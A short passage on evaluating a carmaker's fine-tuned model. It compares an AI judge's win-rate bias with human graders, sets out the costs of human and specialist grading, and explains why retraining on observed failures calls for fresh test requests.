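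The model judge agreed with the graders on 71% of the plain pairs, about as often as two graders agreed with each other. But it gave the tuned model a win rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.3% from the graders, probably because the tuned answers were shorter. A carmaker that had checked only the agreement rate would have trusted the judge and failed the model on plain prompts too.

The human grading requires about 5,000 verdicts. At two minutes per verdict and $15 an hour, the rate Xiao and colleagues paid, it would cost about $2,500. Grading in specialist fields costs much more. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time for about 3,100 judgements at roughly $48,500.

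The carmaker now adds training examples in which an eight-second answer keeps its warning, and fine-tunes the model again. The carmaker needs new requests for the next test, because it chose the added examples based on the model's failures on the old ones.
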